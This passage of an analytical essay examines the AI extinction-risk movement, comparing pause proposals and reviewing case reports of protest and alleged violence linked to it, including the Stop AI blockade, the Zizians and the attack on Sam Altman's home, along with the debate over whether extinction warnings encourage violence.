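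Some people may also have held extreme views all along and voiced them only when that became easier. Mowshowitz calls the events of autumn 2026 a "preference cascade", in which people reveal what they privately think once they see others doing so. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people and that it hadn't worked. If many others were holding back too, attention would make the movement look more extreme without changing anyone's mind. Old private messages or anonymous surveys could show how common it was to hold back.

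Neglect may explain the movement's tactics better than its demands. Michael Trazzi told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him and that he wanted to do something harder to ignore. He went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week. His account fits the theory well, but his frustration led him to a more demanding form of protest and doesn't show that he had changed his mind about what AI companies should do.

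### How extreme the 2023 demand looks now

People often use "pause" for proposals that differ in how long they last, what they stop and whom they bind.

| Proposal | Duration | What it would restrict | Who would be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | At least six months | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI companies |
| Yudkowsky in *Time*, March 2023 | Indefinite | All large training runs | Every country, by force if necessary |
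| MIRI's treaty, November 2025 | Until development can proceed safely | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for other advanced AI | Superintelligence, and advanced AI until safety rules exist | Developers in the United States |
| Amodei's proposed laws, November 2026 | Perhaps 60 to 90 days per model | Using a powerful new model to develop its successor | AI companies |

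Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed "pacing" in September 2026, as Ronacher (2026) noted in *P(doom)*. Pacing is a slowdown, which is much closer to the demand in the 2023 letter than to the one in Yudkowsky's article. The public was more willing than the companies to stop, but in Quinnipiac's September poll more people chose slowing down than stopping. The pollsters didn't ask either group whether they would accept a risk of nuclear war.

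High estimates of the danger have become much easier to publish. In October 2026 *Time* ran another essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Three years earlier, that estimate would have made him an outlier among AI researchers, and it is still well above their median.

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban artificial superintelligence permanently, whereas MIRI wants to stop only until people know how to build it safely. Bourgon wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed artificial superintelligence". MIRI's proposal is more extreme in its reach, however, because it depends on restricting AI development across the world.

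Other campaigners now ask for an international ban in milder language. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that slowing down would not remove the danger, but that governments could ban superintelligence while leaving other AI alone. He reports that more than 70 British parliamentarians backed his group's bill within three days of Coxon's warning. He wants countries to enforce the ban through controls on AI chips and "credible deterrence". That sounds far less alarming than Yudkowsky's air strikes, but deterrence also requires a threat.

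## Case reports of illegal protest and violence

A few people with ties to the extinction-risk movement have broken the law or been accused of doing so. Their alleged offences range from sitting in front of a chained door to murder. As of the latest reports, most of the violent cases had not reached trial, and prosecutors and defence lawyers gave very different accounts of them.

### Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI

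On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained shut the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down outside. Police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*. Officers cut the chain and gave them citations.

Police have arrested several Stop AI members since 2024. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, was the first to stand trial in San Francisco, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She argued that she had acted out of necessity, to prevent a greater harm, and Stuart Russell testified in her defence. The jury rejected that argument in 2026 and convicted her of four misdemeanours, but the judge dismissed one, interfering with a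 business, on free-speech grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her sentence on 14 August, and credits cut it to seven days, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*.

Kaufmyn wants a permanent global ban on work toward superintelligence, and she finds it "unconscionable" that executives who know the dangers carry on regardless. She was willing to go to jail for a cause long before she joined Stop AI, and had already spent short periods there over nuclear disarmament and international conflicts, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's two founders, has a similar history. In 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Both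 had already practiced civil disobedience for other causes, so the public's indifference to AI risk can't be what first made them willing to break the law.

David Krueger, the AI professor in Montreal, said Kaufmyn could go down in history as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Tens of thousands of people joined the boycott that Parks's arrest set off, while about 20 came to City Hall when Kaufmyn announced her sentence. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end".

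Stop AI has had trouble winning support in San Francisco, but Kaufmyn and her fellow organisers have not become more aggressive. Instead, they have started demonstrating outside City Hall, because they think legislators need to stop the companies. Kaufmyn hopes to win over the president of the city's board of supervisors, who once came to her divorce party.

### Sam Kirchner's break with nonviolence

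Stop AI's other founder, Sam Kirchner, allegedly went much further. He and Reichstadter both belonged to PauseAI before starting Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law.

In November 2025 Kirchner, then 27, allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of Stop AI's leaders, during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Callers told police that he was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman mentions no attack on the offices. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026.

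Of these cases, Kirchner's looks most like what the neglect theory predicts. He moved from a lawful group to one that broke the law peacefully, and then reportedly rejected peaceful methods too. But the reports of his intentions come from other people and don't explain why he changed. He could have been desperate about AI, furious with his colleagues, unwell, or some mixture.

Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence. A group has good reason to expel someone who talks of giving up nonviolence, but expelling him can cut him off from the people most likely to change his mind, as happened to the underground militants della Porta studied. Former colleagues could reduce that isolation by privately staying in contact with him, as Brennan recommends for people in cult-like groups.

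### The Zizians

The deadliest case involves the Zizians, a loose group named after Ziz LaSota, who was once active in rationalist circles. The Associated Press report *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (WTOP News, 2026) links them to six deaths. In 2022 a member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and someone later killed the landlord. On New Year's Eve 2022 someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group, died in a shootout in Vermont.

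LaSota's lawyers say that she rejects the term "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. In June 2026, WTOP News listed charges against her, none of which was for a killing. In November she was preparing to represent herself in a federal gun case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). Lawyers in the Vermont case were still sharing evidence in late September, when a judge complained about the slow progress (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). The date for the California trial comes from a hostile account, Ngo's *Zizian Death Cult Murder Trial Delayed Again*.

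| Defendant | Main accusation | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Ziz LaSota | Possessing a gun while a fugitive | Preparing to represent herself, November 2026 |
| Michelle Zajko | Murdering her parents, and separately providing the gun that killed Maland | Charged with the murders in June 2026; denies killing her parents |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murdering Maland | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty; awaiting trial in September 2026 |
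| Two people in California | Murder and attempted murder in the 2022 attack | Trial tentatively planned for January 2027 |

Authorities say agents stopped the car to check Bauckholt's immigration status, and Youngblut got out and fired without warning. Her lawyers argue that the agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid and had decided to detain the pair by force on suspicion of smuggling people, according to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026). The two accounts differ on how the stop turned violent, but neither involves AI.

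*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) presents the group as an example of violence linked to fear of AI. Abrams writes that LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. But the four non-members killed were a landlord, a married couple and a border agent, and the reports don't connect any of them with building AI. Members also seem to share radical views on veganism, animal rights and gender identity.

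More ordinary conflicts could explain some of the deaths. The Zajkos had been estranged from their daughter, Michelle, for about a year, and the prosecutor said they died hours after her mother texted her to apologise for the rift. Michelle Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. Brennan tentatively suggests that the group believed in always escalating, which would explain a fight with a landlord or a border agent better than a plan to stop AI would.

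The Zizians have clear historical ties to the rationalists, but the crimes alleged by prosecutors have no obvious connection to the argument about extinction from AI, so it would be misleading to count all six deaths as violence over AI.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It briefly set a gate on fire, and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, authorities say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down.

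California prosecutors accuse him of trying to murder Altman and a security guard, and he faces between 19 years and life in prison on the state charges. He pleaded not guilty in May, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal explosives and firearm charges. In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

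His case appears to have the clearest link to fear of extinction. Authorities say that his writings warned of "impending extinction" and that he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. Before the attack, he told interviewers for the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably end the human race, according to Abrams.

His known ties to campaign groups are weaker. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server, an online chat forum, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says that none of them explicitly called for violence and that he was never a member. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone organising a petition could have written the same words, though they sound ominous after the attack.

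He also joined Stop AI's public forum. According to the group, he asked there, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and was told firmly that it would. He then stopped posting, several months before the attack. The rule kept him from discussing violence on the forum, but nobody there heard any more about what he was thinking.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, and his parents said he had recently begun to have mental health problems. Ward called the case a property crime at most, while an FBI official in San Francisco called the attack planned and targeted, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026).

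These accounts are compatible. Someone can be psychotic and still plan a journey, and people in psychosis often build delusions out of ideas they have come across. If that happened here, warnings about AI may have influenced the choice of target without causing the illness. Believing that AI could cause extinction is not a sign of illness, since many AI researchers believe it. Abrams writes that the defendant's beliefs about AI led him to attack, which assumes his guilt and motive before any court has ruled on either.

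The idea of attacking an executive may also have come from outside the movement. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives months earlier. The term refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in a case unrelated to AI.

Altman suggested that a critical profile of him, published that week in *The New Yorker*, had also influenced the attack. But he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

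### Attacks on technology with other motives

People were attacking technology long before superintelligence became a common worry. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, began sending bombs to academics, executives and others in 1978 because he wanted to destroy industrial society. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, studies what he calls anti-technology extremism, whose ultimate goal is to get rid of all technology. Its followers tend to see all technology as one machine in which people are only cogs.

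Several incidents in early 2026 match that description better than they match a fear of extinction from AI. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical equipment near Bourges, France, cutting power to arms factories. Around the same time, Italian authorities detained a man in Rome for allegedly planning terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. Earlier that year, Vulkangruppe, a group that had sabotaged Tesla in 2024, cut off electricity to thousands of people in Berlin. A shooting in Indianapolis was reportedly linked to a dispute over a planned data centre, and people oppose data centres for many reasons.

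Lubrano includes the attack on Altman's home in the same pattern, and it resembles earlier attacks on people who represent technology. But the wider extinction-risk movement has very different aims from Kaczynski's followers. For example, MIRI's proposed treaty would leave today's safe AI systems in use.

Lubrano describes a quiet rise in anti-technology extremism over the past fifteen years. He acknowledges that there is no comprehensive global database of attacks, and that researchers have often misclassified them, even listing Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Without such a database, it is hard to tell how much violence has increased, or how much of any increase is due to AI.

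### The dispute over responsibility

After the attack on Altman's home, critics blamed people who warn of extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research on donors has been cited by David Sacks, told Goldman that it "should not be surprising" when someone takes extreme action after people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She thinks young, anxious followers can become radicalised even if nobody tells them to be violent. Marc Andreessen, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan have similarly argued that apocalyptic claims give people a justification for violence.

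The charge is plausible, because a person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could see an attack on one of them as self-defence. Weiss-Blatt pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urged activists to understand how little time might be left. Elmore was interviewed for it by John Sherman, who later lost a job over his remark about burning down the labs. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but says she is "raising the stakes about doom".

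PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack. Advocates say violence is wrong and would set back their own aims. Yudkowsky's *Time* article did call for force, but by governments enforcing an international agreement. An attack on one executive can't produce such an agreement, and rival companies would carry on building AI. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. By the time she landed, she was getting questions about it.

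Advocates also point out that heads of AI companies have used the same language. Elon Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and Altman told a Senate hearing that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". If such words make violence more likely, these executives share the responsibility, and they help create the danger they describe. But their statements don't excuse anyone else's. Yudkowsky and Soares go well beyond most executives by saying that extinction is close to certain unless governments stop AI development.

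Abrams thinks people who expect the world to end tolerate more risk, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Abrams compares fear of AI with the apocalyptic beliefs of the Islamic State and of white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. Unlike those groups, which tell their followers to kill, PauseAI and Stop AI forbid violence. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. If the poll is right, roughly 100 million adults believe this, and almost none of them attack anyone.

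Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about risks but to rely on facts and avoid "doomerism". Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can easily follow that advice, but Soares could follow it only by hiding what he thinks. If he is right, staying silent could do far more harm than speaking out.

Advocates could still do much to reduce the danger without changing their estimates of extinction risk. They could avoid calling individual employees murderers, and could tell frightened listeners what lawful action might help. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising even more important, because it would "give people something other than violence to do". Brennan's findings about practical tasks support her view. "Death with Dignity" is a harder case. Yudkowsky rejected unethical schemes in it, but its pessimism could still make a desperate person feel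 they had little left to lose.

### Lawful concern as a security threat

In response to such attacks, Lubrano wants police to dismantle violent networks and companies to protect their staff, but he thinks officials should engage with people who peacefully raise concerns about jobs, the environment or extinction. He argues against watching or restricting everyone who warns about AI, because treating peaceful critics as a threat amplifies the message of the most radical factions.

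He also warns that ignoring or repressing people's concerns might make their grievances worse. He told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their objections to new machinery. His warning is close to the theory that neglect makes people extreme. Della Porta's findings on harsh policing support his claim about repression, but give much less support to his claim about ignoring people.

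Kaufmyn's case shows that illegal protest can be hard to classify. She broke the law even though police had offered her a legal place to protest a few feet away. But if officials treated her sit-in as a step toward firebombing, they would be grouping someone who publicly accepted her punishment with people accused of attempted murder. PauseAI, which explicitly rejects breaking the law, has even less in common with those people.

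### How much a few cases can reveal

In The Argument's poll, 27% of American voters thought AI would likely cause human extinction. That would be more than 40 million people, and these reports describe one attack on an AI executive's home, so the belief alone very rarely leads to violence.

Extinction warnings could still make violence more likely. Suppose there would be an average of one attack on an AI executive every two years without the warnings, and two a year with them. The chance of exactly one attack in a given year would be about 30% at the lower rate and 27% at the higher one. One attack in 2026 therefore gives almost no indication of whether the warnings quadrupled the rate of attacks or had no effect.

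Press coverage makes the problem worse. An attack at Altman's home drew reporters from around the world, while most of the sabotage on Lubrano's list got little attention. When the target is the head of OpenAI, reporters also search for the accused person's posts about AI. They have much less reason to look when the target is a bank, so they could easily miss people who fear AI but commit violence for some other reason.

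Nobody has counted the people who feared extinction, thought about violence and decided against it. Some may have changed their minds because a friend in the movement talked them out of it or gave them useful work. A researcher would need to compare people accused of violence with peaceful people who also feared extinction and were of similar age and mental health, and with similar people who had never worried about AI.

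The incidents described here all happened before September 2026, when the warnings reached a much larger audience. So they can't show whether people who fear extinction become less likely to turn to violence once others take them seriously, or whether a larger audience includes more people who might become violent.
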